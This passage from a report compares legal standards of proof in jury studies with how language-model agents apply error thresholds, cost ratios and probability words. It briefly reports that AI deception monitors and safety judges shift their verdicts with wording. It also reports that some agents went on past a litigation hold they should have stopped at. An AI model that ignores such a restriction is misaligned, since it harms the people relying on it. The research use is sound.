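The size of that effect is uncertain. Four months later, Schwartz and Seaman gave the same instruction to a new group, and only 32.8 per cent found the patent invalid. They warn against comparing the two runs directly because the participants were different. Even so, the drop between runs is almost as large as the original difference between the two standards. An earlier pilot with 150 law students found no significant difference between instructions.

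### What people think the words mean

Surveys suggest one reason verbal standards have weak effects. In a study published in 1971, Rita Simon and Linda Mahan asked judges from across the United States, and people called for jury service in one Illinois county, to express two of the standards as probabilities. About a decade later, McCauliff reported the answers of 170 to 175 federal judges on all three standards in *Burdens of Proof*. Schwartz and Seaman give the figures from both surveys.

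| Standard | Judges, Simon and Mahan (median) | Jurors, Simon and Mahan (median) | Federal judges, McCauliff (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54% | 75% | 55% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | – | – | 75% |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 88% | 86% | 90% |

Judges and jurors nearly agree about the criminal standard but differ widely on the civil one. The median juror puts the civil standard at 75 per cent, which implies that a wrong verdict for the plaintiff is three times as bad as a wrong verdict for the defendant, though the law treats them as equally bad. The median juror's two standards are also only 11 points apart, compared with 34 for the median judge. If jurors in an experiment interpret the standards the same way, switching from one to the other will change few verdicts, even if every juror applies the standard faithfully.

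Bradley Saxton found similar confusion among people who had just served on juries in Wyoming. Of 68 jurors in civil cases, 38 per cent were fairly or very sure that the plaintiff had to prove the claim beyond a reasonable doubt. Jurors in criminal cases did better. Almost 85 per cent of 183 knew that "more likely than not" was not enough for a conviction.

Jurors and judges also disagreed among themselves, which the medians don't show. A quarter of Simon and Mahan's jurors put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at 50 to 60 per cent, while more than a third put it at 100. Among the judges, 62 of 334 put a preponderance of the evidence at about 70 per cent or higher. Those high answers probably explain why the average of 61 per cent that Radford cites, apparently from the same survey, is higher than the median.

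Survey answers have influenced at least one court decision, although they do not show how a judge would decide a case. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* (Seltzer, Canan and colleagues, 2016) describes an appeal in the District of Columbia in which the only evidence against the accused was eyewitness testimony. The majority held that a certainty of "seven or eight" was not enough to convict, and relied partly on Simon and Mahan's survey.

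Definitions can make the disagreement worse. In *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson asked 200 employees of a British pharmaceutical company to turn one of four definitions into a percentage. American states use two of the four. One describes proof that would make a reasonable person willing to act in the most important affairs of life, and the average answer for it was 89 per cent. The other, which courts have generally preferred, describes doubt that would make such a person hesitate to act, and the average answer for it was 40 per cent.

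Part of this gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. One group said how much proof would make them willing to convict, and the other how much doubt would make them hesitate. A person who answers "20 per cent" to the second question may want to be 80 per cent sure before convicting. Answers to the second question also varied more than three times as much, as one would expect if some people gave an amount of doubt and others an amount of certainty. Participants also rated how well each percentage from 0 to 100 fitted the definition. On that measure the averages were 95 and 79 per cent, but the questions had the same difference in wording. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the word "doubt" confuses people than that they would convict on weak evidence.

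Evidence from verdicts is stronger. Wisconsin's standard criminal instruction ends by telling jurors "not to search for doubt" but "to search for the truth". Cicchini (2016), working with Lawrence White, gave 300 mock jurors the same case with different instructions. Jurors given a proper instruction on reasonable doubt convicted 16 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent when the same instruction ended with Wisconsin's sentence. A group told only to search for the truth convicted at about the same rate as the second group, so the added sentence appears to have removed the protection that the reasonable-doubt instruction gave. Cicchini and White found a significant difference again in *Testing the Impact of Criminal Jury Instructions on Verdicts* (2017). By the following year, more than twenty trial judges had changed the wording, according to Cicchini's announcement of *Is Reasonable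 Doubt Self-Defining?* (2018).

That later study by Cicchini and White concerns states that give jurors no definition at all. Other research on this practice is mixed. In a 1996 experiment by Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick, which Dhami and colleagues review, people set the highest threshold when the judge said they must be "firmly convinced" of guilt. When the evidence was weak, people given no definition set the lowest threshold before deliberating. But in a 1999 study by Koch and Devine, the "firmly convinced" instruction led to more guilty verdicts than giving no definition.

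In a preregistered experiment, Ralston and Aimone (2022, *An Experimental Exploration of Reasonable Doubt*) asked participants how much evidence they would need to convict. Answers were similar whether participants saw Wisconsin's definition of reasonable doubt, West Virginia's very different one, or no definition. Ralston and Aimone suggest that people arrive with a fixed idea of reasonable doubt, which instructions do not change. This is hard to reconcile with Cicchini and White's results. One difference is that Cicchini and White counted verdicts in a particular case, and an instruction can affect a verdict by changing how jurors see the evidence as well as by changing their threshold for conviction.

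*The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception*, a recent preprint, suggests that the wording of a jury instruction can change how likely guilt seems. It compared five instructions in a sample of 896 Americans. One was Colorado's model instruction, which the state revised in 2022 to refer to a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. The revised instruction produced the most guilty verdicts, although the abstract presents this only as a description of the sample. It also made people significantly more confident of guilt than an otherwise identical instruction without the phrase. A definition of the standard should not have this effect, because the evidence is the same. More than a third of participants took the phrase to mean that the defence had to prove something.

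### How a verdict changes the evidence

Calculating a threshold from the relative harms of different errors assumes that the fact-finder first estimates a probability and then compares it with the threshold. Research on how people reach verdicts finds that jurors instead build a story from the evidence. Once one story begins to look better, they give more weight to evidence that fits it and less to evidence that does not. These changes, which psychologists call coherence shifts, happen without jurors noticing and leave them overconfident.

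This could defeat a high standard of proof. Suppose that a fair reading of the evidence puts the probability of guilt at 80 per cent and the threshold is 91. A juror who leans towards guilt may begin to distrust the alibi witness, then find the eyewitness more persuasive, and end up 95 per cent sure. If a stricter standard simply led jurors to reinterpret the evidence more, it would protect nobody. (Developers who train language models to apply stated costs have to watch for a similar distortion.)

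Glöckner and Engel (2013), in *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, tested whether coherence shifts undermine the standards of proof and found that they did not. Conviction rates were lower under a standard American instruction on reasonable doubt than under one on preponderance of the evidence. This is good evidence against the most worrying version of the theory, in which jurors adjust their reading of the evidence to meet whatever standard the judge sets.

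Coherence shifts can still do harm when a stricter standard reduces convictions. A constant shift of 10 points would make every threshold effectively 10 points too low, as with DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's biased agents. Glöckner and Engel also found that participants' numerical estimates of the standards were inappropriate, so fewer convictions under the stricter standard do not show that either threshold was right.

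### Whether a longer sentence raises the threshold

Kaplan's theory predicts that jurors should require more certainty when the penalty is heavier, because a wrongful conviction then does more harm. A 1978 experiment by Norbert Kerr gave this some support. Mock jurors convicted less often of first-degree murder and manslaughter when the penalty was severe, although the result was only marginally significant and the pattern was slightly reversed for second-degree murder. Jonathan Freedman and colleagues later failed to reproduce the effect in nine studies with more than a thousand adults.

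Teitcher (2017), in *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions*, argued that these studies had measured the wrong thing. A conviction rate depends on how strong jurors think the evidence is as well as on their threshold. Teitcher's thesis, supervised by Nicholas Scurich, separated the two by collecting both a verdict and an estimate of the probability of guilt, p, from each participant. A logistic regression then relates q, the chance of a guilty verdict, to p:

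ln[q / (1 − q)] = a + b × p

The threshold is the value of p at which a guilty verdict and an acquittal are equally likely. There q is 0.5 and the left side is zero, so

p* = −a / b

If a is −9 and b is 12, for example, the threshold is 0.75. Dividing 0.75 by 0.25 gives a cost ratio of three, the ratio that best explains the verdicts given the jurors' own estimates. Jurors don't have to describe their threshold or even know they have one.

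In the first experiment, 102 people read about a theft from a company safe. Half of them also read that a security guard had died, so the charges included involuntary manslaughter. Participants expected an average sentence of 16 years when the charges included manslaughter and 7 years for theft alone. The estimated conviction thresholds were 75 and 69 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error.

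This comparison has a weakness, because the death of a guard makes both a wrongful acquittal and a wrongful conviction worse, so the ratio of their harms might not change. The second experiment, with 297 people, avoids the problem by varying the sentence separately from the crime. A judge announced a short sentence, a long one or none. The recovered thresholds were as follows.

| Sentence that the judge announced | Theft | Theft and manslaughter |
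|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 years | 76% | 77% |
| 7 to 20 years | 80% | 76% |
| None | 59% | 70% |

Participants understood the announcement, since it changed the sentence they expected the judge to impose. But their thresholds were barely different when the announced sentence was long rather than short. Teitcher concludes from the overlap of all the confidence intervals that the thresholds did not differ, but overlap is a weak test. The gap between 59 and 80 per cent for theft is more than twice its standard error, though with fifteen comparisons among six groups it may well be chance. The experiment gives no sign that jurors weigh the length of a sentence, but it leaves open whether hearing any sentence at all makes them more cautious.

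Participants also gave their verdicts before estimating the probability of guilt. Someone who had just voted to convict might report a higher probability to justify the vote, which would distort the recovered threshold.

Teitcher thinks the law arguably requires a stable threshold, since *Winship* set one standard for all crimes. But the jurors' stable threshold counts against Lillquist's argument that vague wording lets jurors demand more certainty when a mistake would be worse. These jurors had a vague standard and a clear difference in penalties, and they did not adjust how much certainty they required.

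Their thresholds also imply that a wrongful conviction is between about 1.4 and 4 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, well below Blackstone's ratio of ten. Yet Teitcher notes that when researchers ask people directly, students and people eligible for jury service tend to say the two errors are about equally bad. That view would give a threshold of 50 per cent, so most of these jurors seem to require more certainty than their stated values would justify.

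### When a number is above the threshold

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells reported that jurors' verdicts can depend on the type of evidence, even when they know the probability and the standard. His mock jurors had to decide whether a bus company was liable for harm that one of its buses might have caused. When the evidence was that the company ran 80 per cent of the buses on that road, jurors put the probability that its bus was responsible at about 80 per cent, but few found the company liable. When the evidence came from a source that was right 80 per cent of the time, they gave about the same probability but were much more willing to find against the company.

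If only probability mattered, the two cases would have the same verdict. One explanation for the different verdicts is that people want evidence connected to the event itself. If another company's bus had caused the harm, a reliable witness would probably have said so, but the traffic figures would have been the same. Lawyers have defended this preference, and it is not necessarily a mistake. But it means that a standard stated only as a probability leaves out something jurors consider important.

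Lariviere (2015), in *Mock jurors made mistakes assigning liability*, used an even simpler case. A company tested a rocket motor with 100 ball bearings, some from the defendant and the rest from its own stock. One bearing failed, and nobody knew where it had come from. All the suppliers had the same reputation, so the probability that the defendant was responsible was just its share of the bearings. Canadian students learned that the defendant was liable if it was "more likely than not" to have caused the damage. The results for the 354 students in the analysis were:

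| Bearings from the defendant | Correct decision | Students who found the defendant liable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | Not liable | 45% |
| 50 of 100 | Not liable | 54% |
| 51 of 100 | Liable | 61% |
| 95 of 100 | Liable | 65% |

Only 57.6 per cent of students decided correctly. Changing the damages from $5,000 to $1 million had no significant effect. Unlike Wells's jurors, many of these students found the defendant liable when the probability was far too low. In explaining their decisions, about 40 per cent relied on the manufacturers' guarantee that the bearings would not fail, without considering whose bearing had failed. The case description mentioned the guarantee, and this distracting detail may have caused some of the errors. A quarter of the students said they had applied the criminal standard, although they had not been told to use it.

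Another quarter, 90 students, reported using the civil standard, and 95.6 per cent of them decided correctly, compared with 44.7 per cent of the other students. Of the 90, none found the defendant liable at 50 bearings, but 91 per cent did at 51. Lariviere concludes that willingness to use the standard was the critical factor. But the students explained their decisions afterwards, and those who found the problem easy were probably also the ones who could describe the rule. The result therefore shows that some people can apply a threshold precisely, but not that the other students were unwilling to.

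Putting a number in the standard may not solve this. In *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, McKinlay (2017) gave a small sample of 67 law students a similar task, with the standard also expressed as 51 per cent and evidence that put the probability at 70, 51 or 50.01 per cent. According to the study's title, such evidence "still defies correct liability assignment". Glöckner and Engel found that people also neglect numbers in more realistic cases, where even very large changes in the stated probabilities had no effect on conviction rates when the other facts stayed the same.

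These results suggest a limit to how much Kagehiro and Stanton's percentages can help. A numerical standard helps only if jurors form their own estimate and compare it with the number, and many people seem to do neither. Practice in making the comparison may be more useful than a more precise instruction. In earlier work that Lariviere describes, a tutorial on applying the civil standard to a lawsuit led university students to make significantly more correct decisions.

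### Mock juries and real ones

Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison or lose money because of their verdict. Lariviere asked participants whether they had decided as they would in a real trial, and excluded 189 who did not say yes. In all, the analysis left out 286 of the 640 people who started. Such exclusions remove careless answers, but real juries may contain inattentive people too. Many older experiments used only students, while newer ones often recruit online, where participants tend to be younger and better educated than real jurors.

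Most of these participants also decided alone after reading a few pages. Teitcher cites research suggesting that written and video versions of a trial produce similar results, and that deliberation usually does not change the verdict. Voting rules can still matter. A Canadian civil jury has seven members, and after four hours five of them can decide the case. If each had Lariviere's 57.6 per cent chance of being right and voted independently, the jury would reach a correct verdict 37 per cent of the time, a wrong one 12 per cent of the time, and otherwise none. (Lariviere gives 24 per cent for a correct verdict, which is the chance that exactly five are right.) Real jurors try to persuade one another, so a jury with one member who understands the standard could do much better.

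A more basic limitation is that most experiments use fictional cases with no correct answer. For example, there is no fact about whether the patent was obvious or the defendant was guilty of theft. Researchers can therefore see whether a stricter standard reduces convictions, but not whether it brings the balance of errors closer to what the law is meant to achieve.

*The beyond a reasonable doubt standard of proof* (Smith, 2022) reviews experiments and field studies and concludes that jurors do not interpret or apply the criminal standard correctly. There is less evidence on how to fix this. Recent work, including studies of Colorado's instruction and research by Ralston and Aimone, compares verbal instructions with one another. The case for using numbers instead still depends largely on Kagehiro and Stanton's 1980s experiments with students, and Woody and Greene's contrary result is a good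 reason not to rely on numbers alone.

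## Ways to state an error tolerance, and what wording changes

A deployer can choose both the wording of an agent's instructions and the kind of statement they make, whereas a judge instructing a jury mostly has to use the words that the law supplies. The online shop could give its refund agent the costs of the two errors, the threshold that follows from them, a limit on mistakes, a set of past decisions, or a phrase such as "only if you are sure". These forms leave different amounts of work to the agent, and language models respond better to some than to others.

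### The refund policy in six forms

Suppose again that the agent can only refund or refuse, and that a wrong refund costs the shop $40 and a wrong refusal $10.

| Form | Instruction | What the agent must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal standard | "Refund only if you are sure that the claim is valid." | The probability, and a number for "sure" |
| Lean | "When in doubt, refuse." | The probability, and what counts as doubt |
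| Cost ratio | "A wrong refund is four times as bad as a wrong refusal." | The probability, and the step from ratio to threshold |
| Probability threshold | "Refund if the claim is more than 80 per cent likely to be valid." | The probability |
| Error-rate cap | "Pay as many valid claims as you can, but no more than 10 per cent of refunds may be wrong." | A ranking of the claims, and an estimate of how many refunds are wrong |
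| Worked cases | Twenty past claims, each with the decision that the shop now thinks right | What the cases have in common, and where the boundary lies |

The verbal standard fails when the agent and the shop take "sure" to mean different probabilities. An agent that takes it to mean 95 per cent certain acts as if a wrong refund were 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. At 70 per cent, the implied ratio is only 2.3.

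A lean specifies which error is worse but not by how much, so any threshold above 0.5 is consistent with it. It also affects only claims the agent is unsure about, so an overconfident agent will rarely apply it.

The cost ratio determines the threshold, but the agent has to calculate that threshold and may get the direction wrong. If the agent can also escalate to an employee, it needs the actual costs, because a ratio does not show whether the employee's time is worth paying for.

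An agent given a threshold doesn't have to do this arithmetic, but if it is given only "80 per cent", it will apply that figure to both coats and socks.

Without its first clause, the cap would allow the agent to refuse every claim, since an agent that pays nothing makes no wrong refunds.

Worked cases convey the tradeoff only if some of them fall close to the threshold. Refunding a claim that is 99 per cent likely to be valid and refusing one that is 5 per cent likely to be valid fits any threshold in between, whereas a refund at 85 per cent and a refusal at 75 per cent narrow the threshold to that range. The agent may also learn the wrong rule from the cases, such as refusing claims for shoes because all the refused claims happened to involve shoes.

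### Which forms agree

Suppose the shop receives 100 claims in a week. Forty are each 90 per cent likely to be valid, thirty are 75 per cent likely and thirty are 30 per cent likely. A calibrated agent with a threshold of 0.8 refunds the first forty, and on average four of those refunds (10 per cent) will be wrong. The cost ratio, the threshold and the cap therefore all lead to the same decisions for these claims.

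Now suppose the agent overstates every probability by 0.08, so it reports 0.98, 0.83 and 0.38. Assume also that it takes "sure" to mean 95 per cent and the lean to mean 70 per cent, and that the worked cases include a refund from the 90 per cent group and a refusal from the 75 per cent group. The table shows how many claims each agent refunds and what its errors cost on average.

| Form | Calibrated agent | Agent that overstates by 0.08 |
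|---|---|---|
| Verbal standard | 0 refunds, $675 | 40 refunds, $475 |
| Lean | 70 refunds, $550 | 70 refunds, $550 |
| Cost ratio | 40 refunds, $475 | 70 refunds, $550 |
| Probability threshold | 40 refunds, $475 | 70 refunds, $550 |
| Cap, using the agent's own estimates | 40 refunds, $475 | 72 refunds, $600 |
| Cap, checked against real outcomes | 40 refunds, $475 | 40 refunds, $475 |
| Worked cases | 40 refunds, $475 | 40 refunds, $475 |

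The cost ratio and the threshold fail in the same way because under both, the agent compares the same inflated number with 0.8. A cap does even worse if the agent checks its own compliance. It believes that only about 6 of its 70 refunds are wrong, so it concludes that the cap still leaves room for two claims that are probably invalid.

The shop can solve the problem by checking the cap against real outcomes, because it then finds that 16 per cent of refunds were wrong and tightens the policy. Worked cases also help, because the agent inflates its scores for past claims too, so a new claim that it scores at 0.83 looks like the past claim that the shop refused. Neither remedy works if the agent ranks claims badly, because no cut-off can then separate valid claims from invalid ones.

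The verbal standard gives a misleading result because the agent's two mistakes cancel out. The agent is overconfident, but its idea of "sure" is too strict, so it makes the right decisions. If the shop later improved the agent's calibration, refunds would stop.

Checking outcomes also takes time. If 16 per cent of refunds are wrong, a sample of 20 still has about a one in three chance of containing two or fewer wrong ones and so appearing to meet the cap.

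### Why a cap cannot settle a single claim

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson asked how to make one kind of error as rare as possible while keeping the other below a fixed limit. Their solution ranks cases by the likelihood ratio, which for a claim is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were valid than if it were not. The agent pays claims from the top of the list until it reaches the limit. Ranking by the probability of validity gives the same order if all the claims come from the same mix of valid and invalid claims.

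The stopping point depends on the other claims in the list. Suppose the shop's 10 per cent cap applies to each day separately. On Monday the agent receives 80 claims that are 99 per cent likely to be valid and 20 that are 60 per cent likely. It can pay all 100 and expect 8.8 wrong refunds, which is within the cap. On Tuesday it receives 50 claims at 90 per cent and 50 at 85 per cent. Paying the first 50 already brings the expected error rate to 10 per cent, so it must refuse the rest.

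So Monday's agent pays claims at 60 per cent, and Tuesday's refuses claims at 85 per cent. Both are mistakes by the shop's own costs. On average, paying a claim at 60 per cent costs $10 more than refusing it, and refusing a claim at 85 per cent costs $2.50 more than paying it.

An agent cannot use a 10 per cent cap on wrong refunds to decide a single claim, because the share of wrong refunds for one claim can only be zero or 100 per cent. Someone with data on past claims can convert the cap into a threshold that the agent can apply to each claim. If the mix of claims changes, that threshold no longer keeps wrong refunds within the cap.

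A deployer also has to say what the percentage is a percentage of. Neyman and Pearson's limit applies to the share of invalid claims that the agent pays, while the shop's cap applies to the share of refunds that are wrong. In Flach's set of twenty claims, an agent using a threshold of 0.65 pays one of the ten invalid claims, which is 10 per cent. It pays seven refunds in total, so 14 per cent of its refunds are wrong.

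The difference grows when valid claims are rare. If 900 of 1,000 claims are invalid, an agent that pays 5 per cent of those and 60 per cent of the valid ones makes 45 bad refunds and 60 good ones. It has kept to a 5 per cent limit on paying invalid claims, yet 43 per cent of its refunds are wrong. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) raises a similar concern about tools that predict violence by people awaiting trial. It uses legal standards of proof as benchmarks and argues that a "high-risk" label often justifies much less confidence about the person than readers assume.

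Caps make sense when the harm depends on the total, for example if a payment company drops shops whose refund fraud exceeds a set rate. But an agent may be unable to meet a cap. *SESR-Eval* (2025) tested whether models could pick out relevant studies for research reviews from their titles and abstracts. It counted a result as useful if the model found more than 95 per cent of the relevant studies and at least half of those it selected were relevant. The models met this standard for only one review, whose dataset contained only relevant studies. A deployer who sets a cap should therefore also say what the agent must do if it cannot meet the cap.

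### How models read probability words

People disagree about what probability words mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. They also take such words to mean a higher probability when the event is more serious. An agent that did the same with the instruction "refuse if fraud is possible" would require a higher probability of fraud to refuse a coat than a pair of socks, which is the opposite of what the shop wants.

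Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to rate eleven expressions of likelihood from 0 to 100. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did in earlier studies, but gave most of them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at about 37. If a manager takes "possible" to mean about 37 per cent and tells an agent to refuse any claim where fraud is "possible", the agent may therefore pay claims with a 45 per cent chance of fraud.

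Asking a model to explain its number made most models more consistent with themselves but increased the differences between models. The same verbal policy could therefore be interpreted differently when a deployer switches models. Petridis and colleagues also cite work by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same word a higher number when it described a statement they believed to be true. This bias was much larger in models than in people.

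Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answer was 4.5 points away from the original number, and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 15 points away. Four small models did worse than if they had answered 50 every time. If one agent passed a policy to another in words, even a 4.5-point drop from 95 per cent would nearly double the accepted risk of a wrong refund.

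A related problem is that a model's expressions of confidence may not mean what people mean by them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 expressions and applied them to answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The human meanings separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance. The expressions became much more informative when the researchers instead estimated each one's meaning from how often the model was right when it used it. A shop that lets its agent report that a claim is "likely" valid would need to estimate these meanings for each model it uses.

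### How far a lean leans

Researchers who screen studies for medical reviews often tell the model to lean towards inclusion, because missing a relevant study is worse than reading an irrelevant one. The prompt in the *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) tells the model to include a study "when in doubt", and users can adjust a numerical threshold in a separate scoring mode. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* uses 800 records to compare prompts with "mild", "moderate", "heavy" and "extreme" bias towards inclusion. The researchers had to test these prompts because they couldn't tell from a phrase like "when in doubt" how strongly a model would respond.

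In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, researchers had GPT-4o keep every study it marked "yes" or "maybe". It kept all 13 studies that humans finally selected, but included 96 too many in the first round. That may well be a good tradeoff in a review of a rare disease, but it depends on the harm of missing a study compared with the effort of reading one, which the instruction did not specify.

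In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence threshold produced by a general instruction to be cautious. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an option to decline, and told it, "It's better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o declined 57 per cent of the questions. Its choices fitted a threshold of about 77 per cent, which implies that a wrong answer is 3.3 times as bad as a right answer is good, although the prompt specified no ratio. The prompt also warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer, so the 77 per cent reflects more than the instruction to be cautious. The threshold was not sharp, and GPT-4o became gradually more willing to answer as its confidence rose.

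### Standards of proof and strict policies

Language models can recite legal standards of proof, but *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that applying a standard requires recognising when one's own certainty falls short of it, and that models are poor at this.

UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* describes a mock trial in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as jurors. ChatGPT at first leaned towards convicting a teenager of helping with a robbery. After the models discussed the case, all three voted to acquit. ChatGPT and Claude found too little proof that the teenager shared the robber's intent. Without a second trial under a lower standard of proof, we can't tell whether "beyond a reasonable doubt" affected the verdict.

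*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 as a judge of other AI systems' behaviour. The model checked 120 conversations for deception, and the researchers changed only how much evidence it needed before reporting a violation. With the original wording, it passed 81 to 83 per cent of the conversations across repeated runs. The pass rate barely changed, to about 80 per cent, when the model had to flag any plausible evidence, but rose to more than 90 per cent when it had to flag only direct and unambiguous evidence.

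The choice of model mattered at least as much as the wording. With the original wording, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 80 per cent of the same conversations and Grok 4.3 passed 95 per cent. The conversations had no known correct verdicts.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, compared the effects of changing a policy's strictness and changing only its wording. Five models judged whether an agent's actions had broken a safety policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one, for example by writing "clear and significant violations" instead of "any violation", changed 32 to 71 per cent of verdicts, depending on the model. All but one of these 516 changes were in the expected direction.

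Weng and colleagues also rewrote the policy, and three human annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. Some verdicts change whenever a model judges the same case twice, so the researchers counted only changes beyond that level. Moving the policy's exceptions to the beginning changed an extra 6 to 9 per cent of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Rearranging the sentences changed an extra 10 per cent of Gemini's verdicts. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes.

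The real changes altered several times as many verdicts as the cosmetic ones, so the figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the judges react to both with "comparable strength". But the cosmetic effect is still large enough to matter, since a shop that reorganised its refund policy to make it easier to read could unintentionally change one decision in eleven. Outside safety policies, *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that models' interpretations of legal language were also unstable when the wording of the question changed but its meaning did not.

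### Thresholds that work in one wording

A numerical threshold avoids the ambiguity of "sure", but models may still not follow it. In another part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues told models to answer only if they were more than T per cent confident, and varied T from 0 to 100. The prompt they used for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen did not work for Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5 per cent of questions until T reached 80, and only 34 per cent above that.

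Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma declined more than 80 per cent of questions when T was 100, where it should decline nearly all. For the main experiment, they chose the paraphrase with which it declined 100 per cent. Their results therefore show that Gemma can follow a threshold when the wording is well chosen, but not that it would do so with any wording a deployer might use.

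Being more explicit may not help. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) added a sentence telling models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer, in order to avoid a penalty, but their behaviour hardly changed.

Adding material to a prompt, such as worked cases, also risks shifting the balance of errors without reducing their number. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared short and long in-context prompts with a basic one for models that classify answers as accurate or not. With the long version, the share of errors that were too lenient fell from 81 to 52 per cent, while accuracy barely moved, from 96.6 to 96.0 per cent. The judges made about 80 fewer lenient mistakes and 150 more strict ones, which is an improvement only if a lenient mistake is at least about twice as bad as a strict one.

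### A cost ratio in three phrasings

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested cost ratios in detail. They turned 768 records from a public diabetes dataset into short patient descriptions. Four models then classified each patient's risk of developing diabetes with one word, HIGH or LOW. The prompt stated one of eleven cost ratios, ranging from a missed case being 20 times as bad as a false alarm to the reverse.

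Each ratio was phrased in three ways. The original wording compared the "cost of a false negative" with that of a false positive and explained both terms. In Variant A, missing a patient was X times as costly as flagging one unnecessarily. In Variant B, a missed diagnosis was "[X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert". A model that interprets the tradeoff correctly should respond the same way to all three.

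Liu and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred HIGH to LOW, using the log-odds

z = ln[P(HIGH) / P(LOW)]

Their mirror test checks whether a larger ratio moves z in the right direction. When a missed case goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, z should rise. When a false alarm goes from 2 to 20 times as bad as a missed case, z should fall. A model passes if z moves in the right direction for most patients under both changes. A model that responds only to "20" replacing "2" fails because its z moves the same way both times. The table gives the average change in z for five of the twelve combinations of model and phrasing.

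| Model and phrasing | Missed cases become costlier (z should rise) | False alarms become costlier (z should fall) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | +0.71 | −0.24 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B, variant B | −0.14 | −0.22 | No |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, original | +0.46 | −0.67 | Yes |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, variant B | −1.45 | +0.08 | No |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | +0.27 | +0.27 | No |

Of the twelve combinations, only the two marked "Yes" passed. With the wording "[X]-fold more serious", the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model became less likely to flag patients as the stated harm of a missed case increased.

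A model could pass the mirror test and still behave erratically at ratios between 2 and 20, so the coherence test checks whether z moves steadily in the right direction across all five ratios on each side (2, 3, 5, 10 and 20). For each patient it uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every step goes the right way and −1 if every step goes the wrong way. The same two combinations did well, with tau positive on both sides for 78 per cent of patients with Llama 3.1 70B and 85 per cent with Qwen 2.5 32B. No other combination exceeded 38 per cent.

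Neither test shows whether the models adjusted enough. By the threshold formula, a tenfold increase in the cost ratio should shift the threshold by ln 10, or about 2.3, in log-odds. Llama's preference shifted by at most 0.71. But a model's preference between two words may not follow the same scale as its estimate of risk, so this is only weak evidence that even the successful responses were too small.

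Simply mentioning how bad the errors were also changed the models' answers. Without any such statement, the models flagged 88 to 98 per cent of patients who developed diabetes and 51 to 72 per cent of those who did not. Telling them that the two errors were equally bad made all four models less inclined to answer HIGH. When the prompt also told the models which answer to favour, as in "when uncertain, err towards high", their error rates varied more between prompts, but larger ratios still did not produce clearly larger shifts.

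Liu and colleagues could identify both the patient's risk and which error the prompt described as worse from the models' internal activity. The models therefore had the information they needed, but they did not reliably combine it.

These models date from 2024 and had to answer without reasoning first, so newer ones may do better. Yamin and colleagues' triage tests, which also compare cost ratios with thresholds, include more recent models. The study still gives deployers good reason to test more than one phrasing, and to reverse the ratio to check whether the agent's decisions reverse too.

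### A warning and a plain description

An agent's caution can also depend on how the evidence describes a risk, even when its instructions stay the same. In one part of *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (Xiao, 2026), agents working with documents came across a litigation hold, a legal restriction on material relevant to a lawsuit. Some versions of the task expressed the hold as an explicit warning and others stated only the facts, but the agents should have stopped in every case.

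| Model | Stopped after a warning | Stopped after a factual description |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 14% |

If refund agents behave similarly, a note reading "WARNING: suspected fraud" might stop a payment that an agent would have made after seeing a record of an earlier refund to the customer for the same coat. But the comparison used only seven cases, and DeepSeek's difference was the only statistically significant one. In a second set of seven cases, about publishing documents, DeepSeek showed no difference, GPT-5.4 again stopped more often after a warning, and Gemini stopped slightly less often, but none of these differences was significant.

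## Whether models abstain when the prompt states a penalty for errors

A simple way to tell a question-answering model how much errors matter is to put the scoring rule in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues proposed this for tests, using the confidence target t described earlier, and a deployer could use the same wording. This works only if the model abstains more as the penalty rises, and most models tested do so too little or not at all.

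### Why state the target

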